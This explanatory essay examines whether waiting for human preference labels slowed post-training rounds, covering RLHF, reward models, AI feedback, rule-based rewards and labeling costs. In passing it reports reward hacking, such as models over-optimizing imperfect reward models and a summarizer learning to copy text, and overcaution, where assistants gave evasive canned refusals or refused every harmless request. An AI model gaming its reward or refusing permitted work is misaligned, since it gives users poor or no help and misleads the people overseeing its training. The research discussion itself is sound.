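# Was Human Preference Labeling Ever the Bottleneck in Post-Training?

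## How a post-training round works and where human labels enter it

Post-training is all the training that turns a pretrained language model into a usable assistant or agent. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text, so a pretrained model tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from one of Meta's Llama models straight after pretraining. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced the right name and then continued with a jumble of dates, executive orders and stray web text. A post-trained model gave only the president's name and the dates of his two terms.

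For several years, preference labels were central to post-training. A preference label is a judgment that one model answer to a prompt is better than another. People supplied these judgments, and the method built on them is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is appealing because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Developers apply the method in rounds, each consisting of data collection, training, evaluation and a decision on what to do next. Annotators need days or weeks to do their part, so they may have set the pace, depending on how the parts of a round fit together.

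### One round, step by step

The standard post-training round comes from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes training GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written, then improving the result with preference labels.

A post-training round starts with prompts. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from what customers had typed into OpenAI's public test page. For the first models, they had labelers write prompts, because few people were giving instructions to plain GPT-3. The choice of prompts largely determines what a round can improve. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes making the prompts more complex as the model improved and aiming them at areas where it lagged.

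The model then generates answers to each prompt, which takes computing time but no human labor. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta sampled one answer from each of two variants of the model and varied the randomness of the sampling to get more diverse pairs.

Next, people compare the answers. Meta's annotators picked the better of two and marked how much better it was on a four-step scale. OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at once, which is much faster because a ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. The judgments are noisy, and OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. When several people have judged the same answers, developers also have to combine their judgments, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) counts as a separate step.

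Reinforcement learning needs scores for far more answers than people could ever read, so developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a model that scores answers. The usual design rests on the Bradley-Terry formula. Each answer gets a score *r*, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

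Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so A should win roughly 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result because the formula uses only the gap. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more likely. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the chosen answer. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if B, so a surprising label moves the scores more than an expected one.

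Next, in the optimization step, the language model writes answers to another set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model toward answers that score well. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts for this step, none of which had human labels. It also penalized the model for drifting far from its starting point, because a model trained too hard against an imperfect score learns to produce answers that score well without being good.

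Meta relied heavily on a simpler technique, rejection sampling, which means generating many answers to a prompt (typically 10 to 30 for Llama 3), keeping the one with the highest score, and training on it. For Llama 3 it added direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. Meta trained the Llama 3 reward model, which scored the answers, on all the preference data available at the time, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO.

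Human labels enter the round again at evaluation. OpenAI mainly measured InstructGPT's success by how often labelers preferred its outputs on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. A team that replaces every human label in training may therefore still have to wait for human comparisons at the end of the round.

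At the end of a round, someone has to decide what to change. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a current version of the loop for chat, in which NVIDIA's developers test the model on internal benchmarks after each pass, look for weaknesses, assemble data that targets them, and repeat the process.

Ouyang and colleagues noted that collection and optimization could alternate indefinitely, though most of their comparisons used answers from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Meta went much further, training five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2 and putting Llama 3 through six rounds, with new preference annotations collected in each. The Llama 2 developers thought it important to gather labels on the newest model before tuning it again, because a reward model is less accurate on kinds of answers it has not seen. Labels on answers from the model in training, or from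 a recent version of it, are called on-policy data. Relying on them can cause delays, because annotators must wait for each new model before they can compare its answers, and training the next version must wait for those comparisons.

### Which training signals need fresh comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes first, trains a model to reproduce example answers and needs no comparisons. For Llama 2, Meta stopped collecting these examples at 27,540 and shifted annotators toward comparisons, because it found that the model's own answers were often as good as the handwritten ones. By Llama 3, most of the fine-tuning data was model-generated. Earlier comparisons can still affect this stage indirectly, because a reward model trained on them often selects which generated answers to keep.

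AI feedback means preference labels or scores that a model produces instead of a person. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed a model two answers to a harmful request and asked, as a multiple-choice question, which one better satisfied a written principle. They mixed these labels with human labels for helpfulness and trained a reward model in the usual way. One of their stated motives was to iterate faster, since changing the objective would no longer require new human labels. Although AI feedback needs no new human comparisons, the model that gives it, called the judge, may have been trained on existing ones. NVIDIA trained the judge for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) largely on existing collections of human preferences, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same data mix a few months later.

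Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check, such as a passing test or a correct final answer. One training set in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) holds 2,847 programming problems from past olympiad-level contests. The system compiles and runs each solution, then gives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. Nobody compares answers, so this process needs no new preference labels, but people still have to build the problems and the checks. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) used five sets of expert-built tasks from Surge AI, a data company.

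Current recipes mix all of these. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes the 2026 pattern as training many specialist models and merging them into one. Nemotron 3.5 Super follows this pattern. Only its chat and alignment specialist trained mainly on preferences, and that specialist's data included newly collected preference labels. It handled 20% of the prompts in the first stage of merging and 30% in the second. Preference data was central to post-training in 2022 and is now one part of it.

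### Latency, throughput and cost

"Human labels are slow" can mean that labels take a long time to arrive, or that too few arrive each week. People also say it when their real complaint is that labels are expensive.

Latency is the time between asking for labels and getting them. Lambert, writing about buying preference data, reports that customers must book annotators weeks ahead for high-demand areas such as mathematics and coding. Throughput is the number of labels that arrive per week. Lambert also reports that a typical contract delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, with the early batches going largely to calibration. A smaller contract costs about $500,000.

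A vendor's lead time, throughput and price affect the labeling schedule differently. In a hypothetical example, a team needs 60,000 labels, and the vendor delivers the first 20,000 three weeks after the order and another 20,000 each week after that. The team has all its labels at the end of week five. It would have them in week four if the vendor doubled its throughput, or in week three if the vendor delivered the first batch two weeks sooner. Halving the price would not change the finish date.

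Only latency and throughput can delay a round directly. Cost can affect timing indirectly, because money hires annotators. But Lambert describes vendors as limited by how many people they can organize and as favoring customers with large budgets, so a bigger budget may mostly move a team ahead of other customers. A team that cannot afford labels usually uses AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead, so it isn't waiting for labels. Evidence that an AI judge costs a small fraction of what annotators cost therefore does not, by itself, show that rounds got shorter.

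### Experiments, rounds and releases

"Iteration" is just as ambiguous. In its narrowest sense, it means a single experiment, which is one training run with something changed, such as the learning rate or the mix of data. For Llama 3, Meta ran several of these at each training stage and averaged the resulting models. A round contains many such experiments, along with the data collection, evaluation and decisions around them. A release cycle, the time from one public model version to the next, may contain many rounds, such as the six behind Llama 3.

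Labeling affects experiments, rounds and releases differently. A team can run many experiments on labels it already has while it waits for the next batch. A release may depend on safety tests or a launch date unrelated to annotation. The claim that labels slowed iteration is most plausible for rounds, and evidence about experiments or releases does not necessarily apply to them. Faster rounds may not lead to an earlier release, since a team may spend the saved time on an extra round.

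### What it would mean for labels to be the bottleneck

Suppose annotators need three weeks to label the next batch. Meanwhile, the team has two weeks of other work to do for the round, such as repairing an evaluation and preparing data for supervised fine-tuning. Training and testing begin once both are finished and take two more weeks, so the round lasts five weeks.

The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, and it determines how long the round takes. Here it runs from labeling through training to testing. The exposed wait is the part of labeling time when the rest of the round stands still. Labeling took three weeks and the team had useful work for two of them, so the exposed wait was one week. An input is the binding constraint if easing the limit on it would shorten the round and easing the limit on any other input would not. Labels were the binding constraint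 during the idle week, because finishing the evaluation repairs sooner would not have shortened the round.

If the labels arrived overnight, the round would shrink only to four weeks, because the next step would still have to wait for the two weeks of other work. Amdahl's law is the general rule that speeding up one part of a process can save no more than that part's share of the total time. If the other work had taken four weeks, faster labels would have saved no time, even though annotation took three weeks and may have cost half a million dollars.

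The length of a labeling contract is weak evidence of whether labeling was the bottleneck, because teams can do other work while they wait for labels. Meta, for instance, trained its first Llama 2 reward models on public preference datasets while its own annotators were still working.

The question is whether waiting for human preference labels limited how fast post-training improved, or whether computing, engineering, evaluation and decisions did. One view is that labels slowed teams down, because each round needed new judgments on the newest model and could not properly proceed without them. Another is that teams rarely waited for labels, because they could collect them during other work that took at least as long. A third is that labels did cause delays, but removing those delays gained little because the next-slowest step then became the limit.

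## The view that waiting for human labels held teams back

Most people who complained in print about waiting for human labels were proposing a way to do without them. That gave them a reason to stress the problem, though several had also run such labeling themselves. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, had already trained assistants on human comparisons when they wrote *Constitutional AI*. The last of their four motives for the new method was to "reduce iteration time".

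"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" aimed to save the time spent collecting new human labels "when altering the objective", meaning when developers change their minds about what a good answer is. That aim does not cover a round in which the goal stays the same and the team just wants a better model. It also does not cover helpfulness, for which the paper still used 135,296 human comparisons.

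Anthropic had recently changed its objective. For an earlier assistant, it had simply asked annotators to pick the more harmless of two answers. Evasive answers did well, so the assistant learned to give canned replies such as "I can't answer that". The researchers now wanted an assistant that would explain its objections. They gave annotators new instructions for comparing the finished models, but the human labels available for training predated the change, and Bai and colleagues thought that a reward model trained on them probably still rewarded evasiveness. With AI feedback, they could change the objective by editing a few sentences and having a model relabel the pairs. When some of the new models were too harsh, the researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

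In earlier work, Bai and colleagues had found it valuable to keep updating the reward model with labels on the newest model's answers. They also expected that AI feedback could automate that whole loop, which would speed up ordinary rounds too, but they listed this automation as future work.

Others made the complaint in more general terms. In *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) called gathering good human preference labels "a key bottleneck". They were mainly concerned with scale, and they did not have to wait for training labels themselves because they used about 92,000 comparisons that OpenAI had already collected. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) lists the "slow pace" of human data collection among the main problems that AI feedback was meant to solve. These statements show that researchers believed labels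 were slow, but not how much shorter a round would have been without them.

### The argument in four steps

The general case for the view goes roughly like this:

1. Preference labels are useful only if they are on-policy, so labels on an old model's answers are of little help in improving a new one.
2. Each improved model therefore needs new human labels.
3. Collecting them takes weeks.
4. The round therefore has to wait until they arrive.

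If all these claims were true, faster labeling would shorten every round. The claim that labels take weeks is fairly well supported. The others need qualifying, and the weakest is the claim that slow labels kept teams waiting.

### How fast labels go out of date

*Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reports that a reward model's accuracy "degrades greatly" when the language model's answers change, for instance after a round of reinforcement learning or DPO.

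Meta has published figures on how quickly this can happen. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in social chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In late 2024, the team added a new batch of labels every month or so and retrained the reward model on everything collected so far. They then tested each reward model on every batch, including later ones. The table gives the percentage of human choices each reward model predicted correctly when annotators judged existing conversations, where guessing would score 50%.

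| Reward model trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September reward model lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing when tested on the next batch, dated 25 days later, instead of its own. Training on October's labels brought accuracy on that batch back up to 72.1%. The drop was worse when annotators chatted with the characters themselves. In that setting, the September model scored 60.8% on its own batch and 50.3% on October's, which is about chance.

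This is good evidence that labels become outdated, but some of the drop may reflect new subject matter rather than changes in the language model, because many of the conversations came from live traffic and Meta was adding features such as image generation. A product built for entertaining conversation may also drift faster than a general assistant.

The old labels also remained valid, though incomplete. The December reward model, trained on all the batches, did slightly better on September's choices than the September model had. Nie and colleagues attribute this to consistent annotation guidelines. Meta similarly found no sign that public comparisons of other models' answers hurt the reward models for *Llama 2*, and it kept those comparisons in the training mix after its own labels arrived.

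A team can keep training on incomplete labels, at some risk. One of the reward models for Meta's chat characters scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. But in a live test, engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engage with the product, fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard against a reward model that was unreliable on the new answers. Afterward they aimed for a win rate of about 60%, with a ceiling of 65%, which meant changing the model less in each round.

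This suggests a better version of the bottleneck view, in which a shortage of fresh labels can limit how much a team safely gains from a round even if no one stops work to wait for them. *Llama 2* offers some support for this. Meta's reward models were still becoming more accurate as labels accumulated, and its developers expected better reward models to produce better chat models. More labels would probably have meant more progress per round, though not necessarily shorter rounds.

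### Fresh answers do not always need fresh human labels

The evidence that each new model needs on-policy data is mixed. Lambert considers such data important but admits that the need for it is "not well documented", and points to developers, such as Meta, that have trained in several stages.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. They trained three small models with DPO for two iterations, using either the model's own answers or a fixed collection of answers from elsewhere. The same automatic labeler chose the better answer in both cases. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark that measures how often a model's answers beat reference answers.

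In the first iteration, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, gained 9.5 percentage points from its own answers and 3.1 from the fixed collection. A version of Zephyr that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning gained more from the fixed collection (12.7 points) than from its own answers (5.6). But once Zephyr had trained on the fixed collection, a second iteration on its own answers added 12.5 points, while more training on the fixed collection added 3.0. Phi-2, the smallest of the three, got slightly worse when it started with its own answers.

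Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing preference training into two stages. Early on, a model benefits most from varied answers, which a ready-made collection can supply, so a team's first round may not need fresh labels at all. Later, the model benefits more from high-quality answers, and its own answers become the better source. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) warns, however, that relying too heavily on this on-policy data can make training unstable. Leading laboratories presumably spend more of their time in the later stage, so Sun and colleagues' finding weakens the argument less for them.

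A bigger problem for the argument is that a model labeled the answers in this experiment. Sun and colleagues used PairRM, which compares two answers, in place of expensive human judgments. Llama-3 gained the most when the answers were fresh, but nobody had to wait for annotators to read them. Meta's chat team also benefited from fresh material without changing the labels. Engagement depth was 10.6% higher when the team trained on prompts from conversations with the latest model rather than with earlier versions.

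On-policy training requires new human labels only where human judgment is clearly better than the available automatic judgment. It was more reasonable to assume that human judgment was better in 2022 than it is now, but even then Bai and colleagues found that their largest models, tested on 438 comparisons, were approaching the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. They expected larger models to be competitive. The case for waiting for human labels was strongest before 2022 and has weakened as automatic judges have improved.

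### What buying labels involves

The claim that human labels take weeks rests largely on one detailed public account. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook, describes a typical contract with six weekly deliveries. Before these begin, the customer and the vendor have to agree on detailed instructions, including corner cases. Vendors schedule their workforces much as laboratories schedule large computing jobs, so a customer who decides to start later can't always postpone. Lambert also reports that some vendors didn't deliver what they had promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

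A team can expect to discard a larger share of the early calibration batches than of later ones because of quality problems. The labels are meant to visibly improve the model by week four or five. If a team books three weeks ahead, it will first see a benefit seven or eight weeks after deciding to buy.

A schedule like this is awkward because teams need on-policy data. A team that improves its model halfway through the contract has to move the annotators to the new model or keep paying for labels on the answers of a model it is about to replace. Lambert describes a worse outcome, in which the early batches bring no improvement but the team must keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it has little confidence in.

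This is one practitioner's account of a smaller contract, and Lambert says larger ones can vary substantially. It probably overstates the delay for a lab with annotators already at work. Meta received weekly batches for Llama 2, and the annotators in a 2024 OpenAI safety experiment had been labeling similar prompts under similar instructions for several months. Such teams still wait for each new batch, but they don't have to find and train a workforce every time the model changes.

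Lambert also raises the main objection to the last step of the argument, which is that collection goes well only if the training infrastructure, the evaluation tools and the plans for using the data are ready before the labels arrive. Otherwise the team cannot quickly tell the vendor what to fix, and the labels often go stale before anyone uses them. Lambert thinks teams have probably spent millions of dollars on data they never used in a final model. In these cases faster labeling would not help, because the labels arrive on schedule and the team isn't ready for them.

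A defender of the view could reply that a team needs to build this infrastructure only once. Lambert's example of poor preparation is a team's first attempt, so the objection to the view is weaker for experienced laboratories. But newcomers are also the customers most likely to struggle to get data quickly, so the teams that waited longest for labels may often have been the least able to use them. Lambert adds that there is plenty of time for learning and improving the model after the last delivery, which suggests that even a well-prepared team has much work left once it has its labels.

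### When the rules change

The view is most convincing in the case Bai and colleagues originally had in mind, when developers change the rules for what counts as a good answer. Labels made under the old rules can be wrong under the new ones, so a team that trains on them while waiting for new labels may teach the model the wrong behavior.

Safety policies change often enough to make outdated labels a problem. In 2024, OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* gave this as a reason to rely less on human feedback, since existing feedback "might become outdated, requiring new data" if a policy changed. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), which gives the technical details, includes an example of unclear instructions causing the same trouble. Some annotators ranking answers about self-harm favored those with a US suicide hotline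 number, which would not have helped people in other countries. Fixing such problems often meant relabeling old data or collecting more.

Their alternative was to break the policy into short statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as that it contains an apology, refuses the request or judges the user. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the system adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the reward model's score:

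$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{RM}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Here *R*<sub>RM</sub> is the reward model's score, *φᵢ* is the grader's probability for statement *i*, and *wᵢ* is the weight on that statement. Suppose a user asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. An outdated reward model might score a refusal at 2.0 and a helpful answer at 1.5. If the rules for harmless requests put a weight of −1 on refusing, and the grader is certain which answer refuses, the refusal's score falls to 1.0, below the helpful answer's 1.5. When the policy changes, developers edit the statements or the rules for ranking them and refit the weights, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, but they still have to retrain the assistant.

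The method still needed some human labeling. The researchers labeled 518 answers themselves to tune the grader's instructions, and human comparisons supplied the reward for helpfulness. But the method made outdated labels less harmful. Mu and colleagues trained one assistant against a reward model built on old safety data, and the assistant refused too many harmless requests. Adding the rules reduced these refusals by 10% and made the assistant safer.

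The researchers' attempt to train a comparison model on new human safety labels is a useful test of whether label problems stop a round. The first version refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The researchers had asked annotators for varied answers but had not specified how often to include a refusal, and only a third of the data for harmless prompts contained a refusal marked as bad. The safety labels were only about 1% of the reward model's data, but that was enough to spoil the result. The team discovered the problem only after reinforcement learning had finished.

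Mu and colleagues call collecting human data again "a much slower process" than correcting a rule, and they are surely right. But they handled the mistake in their labels by replacing some of the answers with refusals from a hand-written list of about 50 and training a second model, so they did not have to wait for a new batch from annotators.

OpenAI said it had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, so by the time its complaint appeared, it was already doing some of its safety training without waiting for new comparisons. Developers have since used written rules more widely. Lambert's textbook now covers rubrics, which are criteria written for a particular prompt that a judge uses to score answers. *BabelSafe* (2026) describes a safety classifier that receives the policy's rules along with the text it has to check. After a policy update, it was equally accurate on the original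 and the newly added rules. Its developers had trained it on both sets, so the result shows that it could learn new rules without forgetting old ones, but not whether it could apply new rules without retraining.

Written rules work less well where quality is hard to define. OpenAI gave the example of judging what makes a high-quality essay, where it still expected to need human feedback. Developers who change what they want from a model's writing could therefore still have to wait for annotators.

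Even for safety policies, some of the delay that people blamed on labeling was time spent deciding what the labels should reward. VentureBeat's *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research* quotes Lilian Weng, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the difficulty of using human feedback. She said the team would debate the finer points of a policy at length, and the rules might already have changed before it finished.

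## The view that labels were rarely what teams waited for

The view that teams rarely waited for labels starts from cases where labeling took much less time than training. In one of the first projects to train a modern AI system on human comparisons, people spent about five hours labeling, and training took about a day. Defenders of this view can accept that labels go out of date and that a vendor may take six weeks to deliver on a contract. They claim only that other work in the round continued in the meantime.

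### Five hours of labeling and a day of training

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two clips looked better. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to make each choice. A reward model learned from these choices, and the program practiced to earn higher scores from it. These steps ran at the same time, so the program kept practicing while contractors judged its recent clips.

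Christiano and colleagues compared the costs of computing and labor for an Atari run. They rented a machine with one graphics chip for about $700 a month, or about $25 for a day of training. Five thousand labels took about five hours of labor, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Because computing cost about as much as the labor, they concluded that they were "already hitting diminishing returns" on methods that need fewer labels.

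That remark was about money. Halving the number of labels would have saved $18 of a $61 bill, but probably very little time, because the labeling ran alongside training that took about five times as long. Even with instant labels, the run would have taken about a day.

Human judgment could also be quicker than the engineering it replaced. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 choices, which took an evaluator less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula for the backflip by hand, and the resulting flip was less elegant.

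These labels were easy to give, though, because anyone can judge a one-second clip at a glance, whereas comparing two long answers means reading both. The labels also had to be collected throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons collected at the start of training, the results were poor. One program learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Human labels also often did slightly worse than the same number of instant, simulated ones, and the researchers list the contractors' uneven pace as one possible reason. Irregular labeling could therefore worsen the results of a run without making it take longer.

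### Putting labelers inside the training loop

Two years later, a team at OpenAI tried to get human labels on language with almost no delay. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on four tasks. Two were continuing a passage from a book, in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. The other two were summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labelers working through the data company Scale AI picked the best of four outputs.

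OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) compares two ways of collecting labels. In the offline version, labelers judged only the original model's outputs. In the online version, they judged the current model's outputs during training, and their labels typically came back about 30 minutes after the model produced the text.

The online system had a rule for late labels. The model wrote 2 million outputs during a run, and before it could write output number *n*, the labelers had to have supplied this many labels:

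$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right)$$

Here *N*<sub>0</sub> is the number of labels collected before training and *N* is the total for the run. A run that started with 10,000 labels and was due to end with 60,000 would need 47,500 by the halfway point, because the formula requires labels at a faster rate early in the run. If the labelers fell behind, training paused until they caught up, which is a clear case of an exposed wait. The system also kept at least 1,000 comparisons queued so that labelers always had work.

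Online labels clearly improved summarization, where the online and offline models each used 60,000 labels. Evaluators preferred the online model's summaries by 64% to 36% on TL;DR and by 65% to 35% on CNN/Daily Mail. On the continuation tasks, with 5,000 labels each, the online and offline models tied on cheerfulness and split 52% to 48% on descriptiveness. Those tasks needed very little feedback, which may be why online labels made no real difference.

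The size of the advantage on summarization is uncertain. On TL;DR, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, so chance differences between runs must have been large. Ziegler and colleagues could not afford to repeat many runs with human labelers. They warned that the online models' lead on an automatic measure of summary quality might be mostly noise.

### Why the team asked for slower labels

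Ziegler and colleagues considered online labels necessary for their best summaries, but they planned to stop collecting labels online. Gathering labels while training both the reward model and the language model required a complicated system, which slowed software development. A bug in any part broke the whole run, and the researchers often had to switch to offline training to find and fix it, then switch back.

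Scale AI also had to work hard to adapt its quality checks to the fast turnaround. By the time it identified a poor labeler, some of that person's labels might already have gone into the reward model. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had finished.

This made the summaries worse. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and labelers could work quickly by choosing whichever summary copied from the original. The model learned to copy whole sentences, 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% on CNN/Daily Mail. Labelers preferred its TL;DR summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time, though the researchers thought the human-written ones were better. The researchers named data quality as the limiting factor in their experiments and said online data collection had lowered it.

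They also lost a run to an ordinary bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The model learned to produce the text labelers had been told to rate lowest, which was sexually explicit. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training was over. Faster labeling would not have helped, although the researchers suggested that letting labelers stop a run might have.

For future work, the team recommended collecting labels in large batches between training runs, much like the rounds that later became standard. The labels would still cover recent models, but each batch could take far longer than half an hour. The team had required fast turnaround even for its offline experiments, and it planned to relax that requirement too.

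This is useful evidence because the team already had fast labels and chose to give them up. If waiting for labels had been its worst problem, a slower service would have made that problem worse. The researchers evidently expected to gain more from simpler software, easier debugging and better data than they would lose by waiting, though they may still have expected the wait to do some harm. They were running research experiments on a small model, so a delay may have mattered less to them than to a team with a product to improve.

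Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) put the plan into practice at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They sent labelers large batches and retrained on everything collected so far. They also deliberately slowed each comparison by asking labelers to write down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the original post. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room and sometimes discussed disagreements over video. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

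Labelers preferred the new models' summaries to the human-written ones, and this time the researchers had good reason to trust the labelers. The team had also switched to larger models and changed the training algorithm, so the improvement wasn't due to batch collection alone.

Labelers in this project could do most of their work without waiting for reinforcement learning to finish, which took about 320 GPU-days for the largest model. Fewer than a quarter of the 64,832 training comparisons included a summary from a model trained that way. Doubling the number of labels also brought a fairly small gain, raising the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, compared with about 1.8% from doubling the reward model's size.

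Other details of the same project support the bottleneck view. Labeling took thousands of hours, so the favorable ratio from the Atari experiments did not hold for summaries. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison so they could cover as many comparisons as possible. Taking the most common choice of three labelers would have raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. With enough labeling capacity, the team would not have had to choose between more comparisons and more reliable ones.

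### When a team has planned around slow labels

Someone who believes labels were the bottleneck can reply that idle time is the wrong measure. A team that expects to wait three weeks for labels will find other work to do. After a few rounds, nobody will appear to be waiting, even though the team has built its schedule around slow labels.

Suppose labeling takes three weeks, the team does three weeks of other work in the meantime, and training and testing take two more. The round lasts five weeks and the exposed wait is zero. But if the round needed only one week of that other work, and the team did the rest to fill time, then instant labels would have shortened the round to three weeks. Slow labels therefore added two weeks that would not appear in any record of idle time.

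Teams can adapt to slow labels in other ways that are just as hard to see. Collecting labels in batches is itself one such adaptation. Teams can also run fewer and larger rounds, keep using old labels, or put off changing what the model should do because a change would require relabeling.

I would expect this reply to be right about some teams, but it has trouble with Ziegler and colleagues.

The team had first organized its work around fast labels, so habit cannot explain why it moved to slow ones. Someone who thinks labeling was the bottleneck can answer that the team never had the option of labels that were both fast and reliable. Choosing slow, well-checked labels over fast, poorly checked ones shows that it valued quality above speed, but it might well have run more rounds if it could have had both.

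Knowing what teams did while they waited for labels would help more than a record of idle hours, which cannot settle this because we would expect few idle hours on either reading. If the evaluation repairs and data preparation were used in the same round, the team needed that time anyway, but if the team dropped such work whenever labels came in early, it was probably filling time.

Delivery dates could also help show whether teams were waiting for labels. Late deliveries are a poor test, because a team that has planned around a date may stall when the labels are late, even if it couldn't have used them any sooner. Early deliveries are more informative. If a batch arrives a week early and the round also finishes a week early, labels were the bottleneck.

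The best test would be to give a team much faster labels of the same quality, keep its staff and computing the same, and follow it for several rounds. The first round might show little, since the team would still be working to its old schedule. Later rounds would get shorter if slow labels had been a hidden constraint, and stay the same length if the other work did take that long. AI feedback has given many teams faster labels, but it usually changed the labels' quality and price too.

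### Expensive labels are not necessarily slow labels

People also call human data a bottleneck because it is expensive. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (2025), Zhu and Kang estimated that in 2024 labeling cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train leading models. They wrote that if the trends continued, high-quality human data would be "the bottleneck for AI progress".

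For the cost of labeling, Zhu and Kang added up the estimated revenues of companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. For computing, they added up the reported costs of training models such as GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The revenues cover much more than preference labels, since these companies also sell things like expert-written problems and solutions. The computing figure includes only the final training run for each model and, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge, leaves out infrastructure and the research before that run.

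The omission makes a large difference. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that about 10% of this went to final training runs. If the same share held for the other developers, human data that cost three times as much as their final runs would have cost about a third as much as all their research computing. The estimate covered only OpenAI, but Epoch AI has since noted a similar pattern at other laboratories.

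More recent figures also show how large computing bills have become. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% from developers of AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the same six months. Mercor's sales to all model developers were about 6% of Anthropic's expense alone. But Mercor is only one of several vendors, and Anthropic's figure presumably includes the cost of serving customers.

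Zhu and Kang's two case studies avoid some of these problems by looking at single models. Training SkyRL-SQL, which writes database queries, took $360 of computing and 600 annotated examples. At an assumed $100 per example, the data would cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing. At the same price, the roughly 140,000 examples for the reasoning model MiniMax-M1 would cost $14 million, while the computing cost roughly $500,000. The data costs are estimates for human annotation, and nobody reported paying those amounts. Zhu and Kang point out that the data would still cost more than the computing if their assumed price were ten times too high.

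Their estimates, even if right, don't show that anyone waited long. Suppose each of the 600 database examples takes an hour to annotate. For the same $60,000, twenty people working 30 hours a week would finish in one week, while one person working those hours would need 20 weeks.

In the Atari experiments, labor cost more than computing but took about a fifth as long. Labels can also be slow to get but inexpensive, as when a team needs a few dozen judgments from a specialist who is unavailable for a month.

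## The view that removing the label delay only exposes the next one

On this view, teams did wait for labels, but ending that wait may not have gained them much. A round also includes engineering, training, evaluation and a decision, which take as long as before even when labels are instant. A team that switches to AI feedback would therefore finish a round somewhat sooner, but it would still have to wait for these other steps.

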